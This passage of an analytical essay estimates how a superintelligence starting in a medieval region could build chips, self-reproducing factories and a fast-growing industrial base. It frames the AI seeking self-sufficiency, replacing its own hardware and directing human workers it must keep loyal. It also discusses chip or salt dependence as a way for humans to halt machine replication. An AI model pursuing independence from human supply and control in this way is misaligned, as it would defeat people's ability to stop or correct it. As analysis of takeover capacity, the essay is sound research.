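A fab's building is easier to make than its equipment. Intel expected to use 45,000 US tons of steel (about 41,000 tonnes) and 10.5 million hours of work to build Fab 42 in Arizona. The medieval region's blast furnaces, at 3,000 tonnes a year, would take nearly 14 years to produce that much metal. The region's 12,500 workers, each working 2,500 hours a year, could put in the hours in four months, though Intel's builders also had a crane that could lift 300-ton roof sections. Most of the money for a fab goes on equipment, and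 the building is no use without it.

But these costs come from making chips for the whole world. The superintelligence needs only about 37 wafers to replace its 1,000 processors, even at the 44% yield of a very good fab. One NXE:3800E could print a layer on all of them in ten minutes. A machine a thousand times slower would still finish the layer in about seven days, so the superintelligence could choose methods that no company would use for mass production.

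The most promising of these is to draw the pattern with an electron beam, which needs no mask and no EUV light. Electron microscopes date from the 1930s, and modern electron beams can draw lines about ten nanometres wide. The time to draw one layer is

t = (S × A)/I

where S is the charge the photoresist needs per unit of area, A is the area to be drawn and I is the beam's current. If the photoresist needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, and lines fill half of an H100's area, a fine beam of one nanoampere takes about four and a half days. Twenty such layers would take three months for one chip, if the coarser layers came from an ordinary printing machine. A dozen beams could attempt about 48 chips a year.

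That looks fast enough, but it would be very hard. The beam would have to stay within about a nanometre of its intended position for days, and the temperature would have to stay almost constant. The yield problem would also remain, because a slow machine gives dust more time to land. Electron beams mainly remove the need for EUV, and the superintelligence would still have to get hundreds of other steps right.

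### Chips made in a garage

One skilled person can make much simpler chips. In 2018 Sam Zeloof, a high-school student in New Jersey, made an amplifier chip with six transistors in his family's garage. In 2021 he made a chip with 100 transistors and the same ten-micrometre feature size as the Intel 4004, though it was a test grid of transistors, not a processor. He reported that, of the first 15 chips, at least one had every transistor working and at least two more mostly worked.

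Zeloof's work shows that a person can carry out the steps without a fab, but he depended on industry for nearly everything else. He bought surplus factory wafers that already had two of the most delicate layers, a very thin insulating oxide and a film of silicon. He also bought the photoresist, the doping solution, vacuum pumps and a broken electron microscope, which he repaired. He printed his patterns by shining a modified video projector through a microscope, and the projector contained a chip with hundreds of thousands of tiny mirrors.

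Some of these purchases have older substitutes. In 1970, Intel's engineers cut the patterns for the 4004 by hand in sheets of red plastic film, about 500 times larger than the chip, and used a camera to shrink them onto masks, so they didn't need a projector like Zeloof's. Craftsmen in 1200 could cut such patterns if somebody supplied the film. The optics are manageable too. Light from a mercury lamp, with a wavelength of 365 nanometres, and a lens with a numerical aperture of 0.3 can print features about one micrometre wide if k₁ is 0.8. ASML still sells machines that use this light.

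Others have tried to shrink the whole fab. Minimal Fab, a Japanese project, uses wafers only half an inch (about 13 millimetres) across and machines 30 centimetres wide. Wafers travel between the machines in sealed capsules, so the room doesn't have to be clean. Zeloof later founded Atomic Semi with the chip designer Jim Keller to build small fabs that can make chips quickly. Students at Carnegie Mellon University started Hacker Fab, which publishes designs for cheap chipmaking equipment. A small fab that needs little clean space would suit a medieval kingdom much better than a full-size fab like Intel's, although all these projects buy their motors, pumps, computers and chemicals.

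Once the region had pure silicon, another five years seems a reasonable guess for its first simple chips. By then its workers would have had up to a decade of practice with germanium transistors. Adding these five years to the earlier estimates puts the first chips 35 to 50 years after the first trial furnace.

### Eighty billion old chips

A superintelligence could try to make up for primitive chips by using many of them. A crude measure for comparing chips is the number of transistors multiplied by the clock rate, which is how many steps the chip takes per second. The 4004 had about 2,300 transistors and ran at 740,000 steps a second, which gives 1.7 billion. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at about 1.7 billion steps a second, which gives 1.36 × 10²⁰. Matching one H100 on this measure would therefore take about 80 billion 4004s.

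An Intel 4004 drew about half a watt, so 80 billion of them would draw 40 gigawatts, more than 2,000 times the combined power of all the mills in the Domesday survey. The chips would contain nearly a square kilometre of silicon. If the average chip lasted a thousand years, about 9,000 would fail every hour.

Smaller features change the result quickly, because they let designers fit more transistors on a chip and run them faster. The same calculation for two later Intel processors gives:

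| Chip | Feature size | Transistors | Clock rate | Number equal to one H100 | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4004 (1971) | 10 µm | 2,300 | 740 kHz | 80 billion | 40 GW |
| 486 (1989) | 1 µm | 1.2 million | 25 MHz | 4.5 million | about 18 MW |
| Pentium 4 (2000) | 0.18 µm | 42 million | 1.5 GHz | 2,200 | about 120 kW |

The measure leaves out how well a chip uses its transistors. A 4004 handles only four bits at a time and runs about 90,000 instructions a second. The basic operation of an AI model is to multiply two 16-bit numbers with decimal fractions and add the result to a third, which might take a 4004 a thousand instructions. It could then do about 90 such operations a second, while an H100 does some 500 trillion. By this standard, matching one H100 takes more than five trillion 4004s, nearly 70 times the number given by the crude measure.

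Matching an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory would also take 625 million typical memory chips from 1971, which stored 1,024 bits each. The wires between billions of separate chips would slow the machine down and use more power, whereas an H100 keeps most of its connections on one piece of silicon.

However, a superintelligence wouldn't have to copy Intel's old designs. The Pentium 4 is a general-purpose processor, and it would take more than 150,000 of them to match one H100 in arithmetic operations. A chip with the same number of transistors, designed only for AI arithmetic, could do far better, perhaps bringing the number needed close to the crude measure's 2,200. *Slowing Moore's Law* notes that the Pentium 4 occupied hundreds of engineers for five years, but a superintelligence could do the design part of chipmaking almost alone.

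Chips like the 4004 therefore could not run the superintelligence, but they would be very useful for controlling machines. A furnace controller reads a thermometer a few times a second and opens or closes a valve, which takes a tiny fraction of the chip's 90,000 instructions per second. Similar chips could guide a lathe, time a chemical process or count the turns of a wire-winding machine. The superintelligence could write a program once and copy it into a thousand controllers, whereas it would have to train human foremen and keep them loyal.

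To replace the server it runs on, the superintelligence would need chip technology closer to that of 2000. By the crude measure, eight H100s equal about 17,000 Pentium 4-sized chips, which would together draw a little under one megawatt. The full solar farm supplies nearly three megawatts on average, so power would not rule this out. About 20,000 more memory chips of that period would hold as much data as the server's GPUs. Fabs printed such chips with deep ultraviolet light, so the superintelligence could keep itself running without building an EUV machine if it accepted less computation per watt. Shrinking features from ten micrometres to 0.18 would still be a huge task.

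### Knowledge that stays in the fab

In Collier's interview, Timothy Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know the settings that keep one specific machine from going wrong.

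Ajeya Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI systems to do this work, since automating it is profitable, so the AIs would have the knowledge when the people vanished. She also argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work it out again by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and learning from experiments.

Cotra's first reply is strong for an AI that develops in today's economy, but it helps much less in 1200. Even if the superintelligence knew every setting TSMC ever recorded, those settings would be for machines it doesn't have. dnhkng gives the example of a morning shift that has learned to allow for a particular tool running slightly hotter than it should. That knowledge doesn't transfer to a different tool. The superintelligence would have to rely on Cotra's second reply, and its workers would have to do the experiments.

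Companies with the same equipment can get very different results. dnhkng cites yields of more than 90% at TSMC and around 50% at Samsung for their three-nanometre chips. These are outsiders' estimates, because neither company publishes full figures. If the estimates are for chips of one square centimetre, the yield formula implies that Samsung's defect density is nearly seven times TSMC's. At those densities, yields for a chip as large as an H100 would be 43% at TSMC and 0.4% at Samsung. Samsung has not closed this gap despite having had years, a large budget and thousands of engineers.

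Even the company that makes a machine can lose knowledge of how it works. ASML introduced its PAS 5500 lithography machines in the early 1990s, and nearly all of them are still running. To support them until at least 2035, ASML has had to recover old documentation and reverse-engineer its own parts, partly because experienced engineers are retiring. Its success in doing so gives some support to Cotra's second reply.

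Past transfers of chipmaking to other countries suggest that people who have this knowledge can pass it on fairly quickly if they are willing to teach. In 1976 Taiwan licensed an ageing chip process from the American company RCA and sent several dozen engineers to learn it. Taiwan's pilot plant opened in 1977, and within about a year it reportedly had better yields than RCA. Taiwan had little chipmaking experience, but it could buy the equipment.

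TSMC began building its first large fab in Arizona in 2021. In 2023 it delayed production, blaming a shortage of skilled workers, and brought in experienced staff from Taiwan. dnhkng reports that American engineers spent 12 to 18 months training in Taiwan. Production began in late 2024, and early yields were reportedly about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes a support engineer based in Chandler, Arizona, whose job is to keep customers' EUV machines running. By contrast, in Kumamoto, Japan, TSMC opened a fab for older kinds of chips less than two years after construction started, in a region that already had many chip suppliers.

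Intel found another way to transfer knowledge that nobody could fully put into words. Under its "Copy Exactly!" policy, it matched new fabs to a working one in every detail that might affect the product, down to the lengths of pipes. This meant engineers didn't need to know which details mattered, but the method requires a working fab to copy.

China has been trying to develop EUV lithography without the cooperation of the companies that have the expertise or their governments. By 2025, a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had reportedly built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The team had access to a modern industrial economy and to parts from older ASML machines.

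In 1200 there would be no experienced staff to hire, so the superintelligence would have to learn from its own failed wafers. If a leading chip takes six months to make and the engineers need 20 runs, one after another, they spend ten years on one process. They can shorten this by testing a few layers at a time and by finding faults before the wafer is finished. ASML sells an inspection machine with 25 electron beams that can reveal some faults up to a month and a half earlier. If every run were shortened by the full month and a half, the 20 runs would take seven and a half years.

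Chips like those of 2000 have fewer layers than today's, and a production run might take two months. The industry needed 29 years and about eleven generations to get from the 4004 to the Pentium 4. A superintelligence that knows what it is aiming for could skip many of them, perhaps reaching 0.18 micrometres in four large steps. Each step would need new lenses, light sources and measuring instruments as well as new production runs, so five to ten years per step seems reasonable. The first chips that could replace its own would then arrive 55 to 90 years after the first trial furnace, if the region had enough skilled workers. The original chips would last that long only if the superintelligence had kept most of them switched off.

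## Machines that make more machines

By the estimates so far, a superintelligence with a pre-industrial start could replace its own chips after 55 to 90 years. To be self-sufficient, it would also need machines that can do everything its human workers do and build more of themselves. Colonisation also requires self-reproducing machines, because without them industry could spread only as fast as its home factories could supply it.

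The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-reproducing machines in the late 1940s. In the version closest to engineering, which Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe, a machine with an arm and a memory tape sits in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks the tape to see whether it needs that part, and either attaches it to the machine it is building or throws it back. When the new machine is complete, the old one copies its tape onto the new machine's blank tape and switches the new machine on. A machine can therefore copy itself in principle, but something else has to make the spare parts.

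### Closure

A self-reproducing system's closure is the share of its parts and materials that it can make itself. A vitamin part is one that the system can't make and must get from outside, as people must get vitamin C from food.

A factory has full parts closure if it can make every part of every machine in it, down to the screws. It has materials closure if it can extract every chemical element it needs from the local ground, and energy closure if it can produce enough power in the right forms. It also needs information closure, the ability to control all this work without outside help, which a superintelligence would provide.

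The list of parts could in principle go on forever. A lathe needs gears, the gears need a gear cutter, and the gear cutter has parts of its own. If each part on the list adds r new parts on average, a list that starts with N parts grows to

N_total = N/(1 − r)

as long as r is less than 1. A list of 1,000 parts grows to 2,000 if r is 0.5 and to 10,000 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, it never ends.

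The list does end, since the world's factories together make all the machines they use. Much smaller systems have come close to making a single product entirely from raw materials. A century ago, Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit took in iron ore and coal and turned out finished cars (Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004). But Ford bought most of its machine tools from other companies, and a self-reproducing factory has to make those too.

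### Why the last few per cent matter

If a factory has closure c by mass and receives S tonnes of vitamin parts a year, the mass of new machines it can build each year is at most

S/(1 − c)

At 95% closure, every 100 tonnes of new machines requires five tonnes of imported "vitamin" parts. Suppose a 100-tonne factory could double every year but receives only five tonnes of these parts a year. It can add only 100 tonnes a year, so after ten years it weighs 1,100 tonnes. With unlimited imports it would weigh more than 100,000 tonnes, but it would need about 2,600 tonnes of vitamin parts in the tenth year alone.

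Raising closure to 99% lets the same five tonnes support 500 tonnes of new machines a year, but the factory still can't keep doubling without either full closure or a supplier that grows as fast as it does. A fully closed factory is also heavier, because making everything takes more kinds of equipment, according to *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016).

Rare elements create a similar problem. Freitas and Zachary calculate how many kilograms of soil a factory must process to get enough of one element for a kilogram of machinery:

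R = O/(E × I)

Here O is the element's share of the machinery, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction of it that the factory extracts. If a machine is 0.1% copper, the soil contains ten parts per million of copper, and the factory recovers 93% of it, R is about 108. The same soil can supply every element, so the total amount of soil needed depends on the element with the highest R.

Freitas and Zachary calculate that a lunar factory designed to use only 18 elements would need to process 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. One that uses 84 elements in the same proportions as American industry would need to process 2,984 kilograms. To make 100 tonnes of machinery a year, the first factory would process 4,500 tonnes of soil and the second nearly 300,000. Reaching 90% closure would take only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery, so most of the digging is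 for the last 10%.

On Earth, ore deposits are far richer than ordinary soil, so a superintelligence in 1200 would have to dig much less. It would still benefit from designing its machines around a few common metals.

### Factories for the Moon

Most designs for self-reproducing factories are for space, because shipping there is so expensive. A factory in a manufacturing city like Shenzhen has little reason to make its own screws. A factory in the year 1200 would have nobody to buy machine parts from, much like one on the Moon, though it would have air, rich ores and people.

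A NASA study in the summer of 1980 produced a design for a lunar factory that could copy itself, published in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). In Freitas and Zachary's account, the starting "seed" has a mass of 100 tonnes and makes the same mass of its own components each year. Robots strip-mine the soil and melt some of it with focused sunlight to form basalt slabs for the floor. A chemical plant extracts the elements using hydrofluoric acid, workshops cast the parts and cut them with lasers, and other robots assemble them. A roof of solar cells supplies about 1.7 megawatts. Setting all this up takes the first year. Freitas and Zachary call their figures crude estimates, meant mainly to prove the principle.

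If capacity doubled every year after that first year, it would reach 512 times the seed's after ten years, or about 51,000 tonnes a year. Freitas and Zachary's best-known figure is far higher, at about a million tonnes a year. It assumes that every existing factory helps to build the next one, so two factories build a third in half a year, and three build a fourth in a third of a year. By the tenth year, about 12,000 factories would have to finish a new one every 44 minutes. Adding individual machines to one growing factory would be less absurd, but the figure still does not account for steps with a minimum duration, like cooling a casting.

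The study aimed at a factory that could make all its own parts, but Freitas and Zachary suggest that it may be cheaper to settle for 90–95% closure and import the rest. Their examples of these imported "vitamin parts" are chips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, start with much less. Their first set of equipment weighs 7.7 tonnes and can't copy itself. It makes cruder machines out of poor alloys, and these machines weigh two and a half times as much for the same job. They plan to start with something like the machines of the 1700s and advance through those of the 1800s and 1900s within a few decades, with each generation of machines taking two years. This is close to what a superintelligence would have to do in 1200, except that it wouldn't have the robots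 and electronics that Earth keeps sending in their plan.

Those imports shrink with each generation. The third generation makes 90% of its electronics, the fourth 95%, the fifth 99% and the sixth all of them. Before it can make chips, the industry has to build dust-free laboratories and basic lithography machines. The slower version of the plan lands a total of 12 tonnes from Earth and ends with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots on the Moon. The faster version lands 41 tonnes and ends with 40,000 tonnes of equipment and as many as 100,000 robots.

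Metzger and colleagues also modelled an industry that never makes its own chips. The mass launched from Earth then grows exponentially, even though each chip is tiny. This is a convincing argument for full closure, but the model doesn't show that a lunar industry could achieve it. They chose the electronics percentages as targets, and nobody has designed a lunar fab that would meet them. They allow the first lunar chips to be much cruder than Earth's, which makes the targets more plausible.

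More recent work keeps the idea of stages. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) predicts that an AI's industry in space would make heavy items locally but import precision components and specialised tools for a long time, so its dependence on Earth would fall gradually.

### A probe and a metal shed

*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) describes a much smaller machine, a spacecraft that could copy most of itself from asteroid material. It would mix metal powder with an organic binder, print parts from this "metal clay" and assemble them with a robotic arm. It could make 47 of its 70 kilograms, which the paper rounds to 70% closure. Printing 47 kilograms would take two to three weeks, not counting the mining, at the 0.10–0.15 kilograms an hour that Metzger and colleagues give for commercial printers.

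The other 23 kilograms come from Earth and include chips, sensors, radios, solar cells and the wiring inside motors. A probe that carried 230 kilograms of these parts could make only ten copies. Borgue and Hein kept the design small partly because the AI of 2020 couldn't have run a large factory without help. A superintelligence would remove that constraint but would still need the 23 kilograms for each copy.

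The most ambitious proposal for Earth is the "Autofac", which the engineer Carl Feynman described in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* on LessWrong in 2024. It is a metal shed about a metre across that weighs 50 kilograms. It contains a small two-armed robot, a lathe, a milling machine, a grinder, an oven and machines for making wire, screws and ball bearings. Most of its control software runs in a distant data centre.

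Feynman estimates that a machinist would need about a year to build a complete copy of an ordinary machine shop. He gets this by subtracting the cost of steel from the price of the tools and treating the rest as wages, and a professional machinist gave him a similar figure. He then makes three adjustments. Making everything a fifth of the normal size cuts the time to a fifth, working day and night cuts it to a quarter, and the robot's clumsiness doubles it:

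1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks

At that rate, one Autofac becomes about a thousand in a year. For comparison, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that robots could earn enough in about six months to double their number.

The materials an Autofac needs are, by weight, 92% steel, 6% lubricant and 2% everything else. Feynman proposes putting Autofacs on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, where they would build their own windmills and steel mills. For each new machine, people would supply only a one-kilogram "starter pack" of items such as electronics, copper wire and grinding wheels. He expects a billion Autofacs within three years.

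The last doubling would require 500 million starter packs in five weeks, or 14 million a day, about four times the rate at which the world makes smartphones. Even at 98% closure, a shortage of vitamin parts would stop growth well before a billion.

Several readers objected that weight is a poor measure of difficulty, because steel is heavy but easy to shape, while most of the industrial effort goes into the starter pack. One reader had worked for a company that spent more than a decade trying to automate its machining completely, but people still had to replace cutting tools once or twice a shift and sometimes clear tangled metal shavings every 15 minutes. Feynman answered that a two-armed robot could do this, and that each solution could be shared with every other Autofac. This answer seems good if the AI is a superintelligence. But the same reader listed many other things the machines would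 need, including circuit boards, plastics, furnace linings and dies for drawing wire, and each of these requires more equipment.

### Do smaller machines copy themselves faster?

The factor of five comes from simple geometry. If a cutting tool moves at the same speed in a small machine as in a large one, it crosses a part a fifth as long in a fifth of the time. The part weighs 125 times less, but so does the machine making it. The time a machine needs to produce its own weight is therefore proportional to its length:

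T ∝ L/v

where L is the length and v is the speed of the tool. His father, the physicist Richard Feynman, had proposed a related idea in 1959, using machine tools to make ever smaller ones (Freitas and Merkle trace plans for building complex nanomachinery back to it).

A smaller machine tool needs a relatively bigger motor. The force needed to cut metal is proportional to the area of the cut, so it is 25 times smaller at one-fifth scale. The force of a permanent-magnet motor is proportional to its volume if its wires carry the same current density, so it is 125 times smaller. Small motors can partly compensate by carrying denser currents, because they lose heat more easily.

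An oven a fifth as long loses five times as much heat for each kilogram inside it, which is a disadvantage. Feynman accepts both exceptions but argues that they are too small to matter inside the shed. Steelmaking is a bigger exception. He guesses that a steel mill has to melt at least a cubic metre at a time, so a colony of small machines would need some large ones. One such mill could supply 15,000 Autofacs.

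Smaller machines also need more precise parts. Clement's parts in the 1830s matched to within 0.05 millimetres, and the same fit at one-fifth scale requires 0.01 millimetres. Dust and metal shavings stay the same size, so they interfere more with a smaller machine.

Cameras and chips don't shrink with the machine either, which matters most for closure. Suppose a full-size machine shop and an Autofac each need 200 grams of electronics. The shop weighs as much as 125 Autofacs, which together need 25 kilograms of electronics. The small machines multiply faster, but they use up 125 times as many chips for each tonne built.

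Freitas and Merkle compared a range of designs and found that replication time rises roughly with the fourth root of mass. On that trend, a machine 125 times lighter copies itself 3.3 times faster rather than five times faster, so an Autofac would take about eight weeks. A 20-kilogram design by the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt would take more than four months. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* suggests months or years for machines of a metre or more that don't use nanoscale manufacturing. All these machines exist only on paper, so the trend is weak evidence. Five weeks is probably too optimistic for anything that makes most of its own materials, but smaller machines would still help with the machining.

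### What people have built

The best-known partial replicator is the RepRap, a 3D printer designed to print its own plastic parts. Its owner has to buy the metal rods, motors, electronics and sensors, and assemble the printer. Ellery, in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), argues that motors are the most important missing part, because lathes, drills, pumps and vehicles all need them.

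Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University, tried to print a motor. His first version used wires that shrink when heated, but friction between its printed plastic parts stopped it from working. A metal version turned only about once a second, because the wires had to cool after each pull. He then went back to an ordinary electric motor and printed the thin steel layers of its core. The printer had to join the layers with small struts, which let unwanted currents flow between them. Ellery saw no fundamental obstacle but expected the work to take a long time.

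Other machines copy themselves from ready-made parts. *Robotic Budding* (2026) describes robots built at Columbia University from identical modules. A robot collects spare modules one by one until it has doubled in size, then releases half its modules as a new robot with the same structure. This process resembles von Neumann's machine in its sea of parts. It solves part of the assembly problem, but people still have to make the modules.

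Robots have also helped to build robots for decades. Freitas and Zachary describe a factory, announced by the Japanese company Fanuc in 1980, where 100 people would supervise robots making other robots. Such a factory shows how far machines can replace labour, but it can buy its materials and chips from the rest of the economy.

### Chips as the usual vitamin part

| Design | Starting mass | Time to make a copy | Closure | Main imports |
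|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA study, from Freitas and Zachary | 100 t | 1 year, after a year of setting up | 90–95%, or 100% with far more mining | chips, ball bearings, precision instruments |
| Metzger and colleagues | 7.7 t, with 12–41 t landed in all | 2 years per generation | rises to 100% | robots and electronics, later only chips |
| Borgue and Hein | 70 kg | at least 2–3 weeks of printing | about 70% | chips, sensors, solar cells, wiring |
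| Feynman's Autofac | 50 kg | 5 weeks | about 98%, with local steel and lubricant | electronics, copper wire, grinding wheels |

Every list of imports includes chips, because they weigh almost nothing and the equipment that makes them is enormous. The steel for Intel's Fab 42 alone weighs as much as 400 of the NASA study's seeds. A factory that doubles every year would take nearly nine years to grow from one seed to that mass, so it makes sense to import chips at first and build a fab much later.

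Ellery proposes using vacuum tubes instead of chips. He calls a chip foundry "totally infeasible as part of a self-replicating system." A vacuum tube controls a current with a heated filament and metal electrodes inside an evacuated bulb. Tubes need only a few materials, mainly glass or ceramic, nickel and tungsten. They can also last a long time if left on, and one BBC transmitter tube ran for more than 26 years.

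Ellery would print simple circuits that imitate networks of neurons, rather than a general-purpose computer. He tested one with two artificial neurons, and it steered a small robot around obstacles. Like the 4004, such circuits could control motors and furnaces but couldn't run the superintelligence, which would stay on its original chips and send instructions by radio.

Ellery's design still imports salt. Its chemical plants reuse sodium and chlorine, but both are scarce on the Moon. He would keep this dependence on purpose, so that people on Earth could stop the machines from multiplying by withholding salt. Withholding salt wouldn't work on Earth, where the sea has plenty, but withholding chips might. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) develops the same kind of lunar industry, which recycles all its reagents.

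### Arriving with a crate of chips

A seed that brings its own stock of chips can put off making them, but the stock pays for only a limited number of doublings. If chips make up a fraction v of each machine's mass, and the seed of mass M₀ arrives with a total mass V of chips, the number of doublings is

log₂(V/(v × M₀))

Suppose chips make up 0.01% of the machinery by mass, or ten kilograms in a 100-tonne factory. One tonne of chips is then enough for the factory to grow to 10,000 tonnes, which is 6.6 doublings. Ten tonnes is enough for ten doublings, so bringing ten times as many chips adds only 3.3 doublings. Some of the chips would also be needed to replace ones that fail. Still, ten doublings would make the factory much heavier than Fab 42, and building a fab would then take a much smaller share of the factory's output.

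The superintelligence in the base case arrives with AI processors, which would be wasted on controlling drills. A crate of cheap controllers and sensors would be far more useful. If each robot needs 100 grams of them, one tonne is enough for 10,000 robots, close to the 12,500 workers available at the start. With the crate, the region could begin building crude robots once it had a workshop as good as Clement's, 15 to 25 years after the first trial furnace. Without it, the region would have to wait for its first simple chips, after 35 to 50 years, or control the robots with tubes or germanium transistors.

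The rest of each robot would still take a lot of work to build. With 20 motors each, 10,000 robots need 200,000 motors. If one worker takes a day to wind and assemble each motor, the job would take 800 worker-years, and people would have to do it until the robots could. Without a fab, the robots would stop for good once the spare controllers ran out.

### Colonisation beyond Earth

An industry can spread without every site being able to make everything it needs. Metzger and colleagues imagine a network in which one laboratory makes chips for the whole Moon. On Earth, ships and roads could link new mines and factories, so a superintelligence could expand from one industrialised region into others without building a chip factory in each.

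Deliveries to other planets and asteroids are slower but still possible. In the same plan, the fifth lunar generation stockpiles material for six spacecraft to carry 72 tonnes of equipment to the asteroid belt, burning about 1,400 tonnes of propellant made from lunar ice. The belt has metals, water, carbon and sunlight, and Metzger and colleagues expect industry there to outgrow all of Earth's within a few decades. That forecast depends on their model's assumption of full closure.

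Imports are practically impossible between stars. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) considers probes that travel at 1% of the speed of light and would take more than 400 years to reach the nearest star. It argues that such a probe would be a collection of different machines that can reproduce together. An interstellar probe designed in 1980 would have weighed 443 tonnes without fuel and taken about 54 years to copy itself. At 1% of light speed, travel would take up nearly 90% of each generation, so faster copying would hardly speed up the probes' spread.

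The philosophers Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argue that humanity could be ready within decades to launch a project to colonise the reachable universe. Epoch AI praises their treatment of the physics, but somebody would still have to develop the probes, and chips would be one of the difficulties. If stored chips failed at 1% a year, as assumed for the superintelligence's spares, fewer than 2% would still work after a 400-year journey. Cold storage might slow the failures, though cosmic rays would damage the chips over that time. The probe would need enough working chips on arrival to run its mines and workshops until it could make new ones, and it would have no local workers to help.

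## How fast an industrial base can grow

Once an industry can make all its own machines, its growth depends on how quickly those machines can make more. The most detailed estimate comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of essays by Damon Binder, a physicist at the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving. He calculates that a modern economy could double in about a year if robots and AI did all the work, whereas today's economies take decades.

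### Two industries by hand

Binder works from input-output tables, which show how much of every industry's product each industry uses. Suppose an economy has only steelworks and machine shops. Making a tonne of machines uses 1.25 tonnes of steel, because a fifth of the steel ends up as shavings. Both industries also need machines of their own:

| Industry | Steel used per tonne made | Machines needed to make one tonne a year |
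|---|---|---|
| Steelworks | none | 0.4 t |
| Machine shops | 1.25 t | 0.75 t |

The economy starts with 125 tonnes of machines, 50 in the steelworks and 75 in the machine shops. The steelworks can make 50/0.4 = 125 tonnes of steel a year. That is exactly enough for the machine shops, which can make 75/0.75 = 100 tonnes of machines. If a tenth of all machines wear out each year, 12.5 tonnes of the new ones replace them and 87.5 tonnes add to the stock. The growth rate is 87.5/125, or 0.7 a year.

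New machines start making machines as soon as they are ready, so growth compounds continuously. At a rate of 0.7 per year, the doubling time is ln 2/0.7, or about one year. This rate is the economy's Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady growth it can reach if it reinvests all its output.

Growth depends heavily on the mix of machines. With 100 tonnes in the steelworks and only 25 in the machine shops, the same economy could make just 33 tonnes of machines a year. Most of its steel would go unused, and the economy would at first grow by only about 17% a year.

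With hundreds of industries, the calculation becomes

(A + D + g × B) x = x

Here x lists the output of every industry. For each unit of output, A gives the materials an industry uses up, D the replacements for its worn-out equipment, and B the equipment it must have. The Von Neumann growth rate is the value of g at which some mix of outputs satisfies the equation.

The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) reports that he was right to within a couple of percentage points. That is good evidence for the method in an economy that changes slowly, but Binder applies it to one that would change faster than any in history.

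### An automated economy with present methods

Binder takes the American tables for 2017, with 398 industries, and replaces every worker with machines. He assumes that a $30,000 robot working day and night does the work of about four people, and that a server with eight H100s does the mental work of about 130. He leaves production methods otherwise unchanged. At current operating hours, this economy would double in 1.2 years.

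Factories could also run around the clock, as in wartime, and stop only for maintenance. Binder calls this emergency utilisation. He then adds the things that would slow growth, one at a time:

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Dearer mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
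| Time to build and install equipment | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The costs of robots and computing make little difference. If both were ten times higher, the doubling time in the second row would rise only to 1.5 years. Consumption makes the most difference and is the hardest to predict. The last row uses a standard economic model of saving, but a country in an arms race might consume much less. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvested only half, the other would have about twice its output after two years.

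The result doesn't depend much on American data. With free labour and current operating hours, Binder gets doubling times from 1.0 years for France to 1.8 years for Germany. He leaves out Britain and Ireland because their figures are unreliable.

A real economy would start with the wrong mix of industries for fast growth. Machinery makes up about 1% of American output but would make up 17% in the mix that grows fastest. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore calculates the fastest route from one mix to the other, assuming people keep consuming as much as they do now. On that route, energy production doubles in about four years and doubles again in about two more. Tearing down existing buildings for their materials hardly helps, because most of the surplus is housing.

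Starting small adds less delay than one might expect. In a simpler model, investing 13% of national income in automated industry doubles total output in about five years, while investing only 0.1% doubles it in about twelve. The second investment is 130 times smaller, but the automated industry makes up the difference by doubling about seven times.

### The cost of waiting for a factory

Materials in a half-built factory produce nothing. Suppose that capital could grow at a rate r if new equipment worked immediately, but that it takes L years to start working. The equipment that starts today then came from the smaller economy of L years ago, so the actual growth rate g is

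g = r × exp(−gL)

If r is 0.8 a year and the delay L is half a year, the growth rate g is about 0.59 a year, and the economy doubles in 1.17 years, compared with 0.87 years if there were no delay. Doubling r to 1.6 raises g only to 0.98, because the same delay slows growth proportionally more when r is higher. With r at 0.8 and a two-year delay, the economy would take 1.8 years to double.

L should be shorter than the construction time, because builders add materials gradually and the average beam sits unused for only about half of the project. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could put up large buildings in three to six months, which is plausible for a shed full of assembly lines. He accepts that some processes, such as hardening concrete and curing furnace linings, would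 still have a minimum duration. Making a wafer of advanced chips now takes about 90 days, and he assumes AI could cut this to about a third.

### Ore and energy

Growth uses up the best ores first. Copper ore typically contained about 2% metal in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that if the economy grew tenfold, the next mines would have to use ore with about 0.15%, and that each tonne of copper would take 3.3 times as much mining equipment as it does now. Below roughly 0.1%, copper atoms are scattered through ordinary rock instead of forming their own minerals, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

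Even so, metals would hardly slow growth, because mining is a small part of the economy, iron is plentiful, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc all needed 20 times as much equipment, Binder's growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75.

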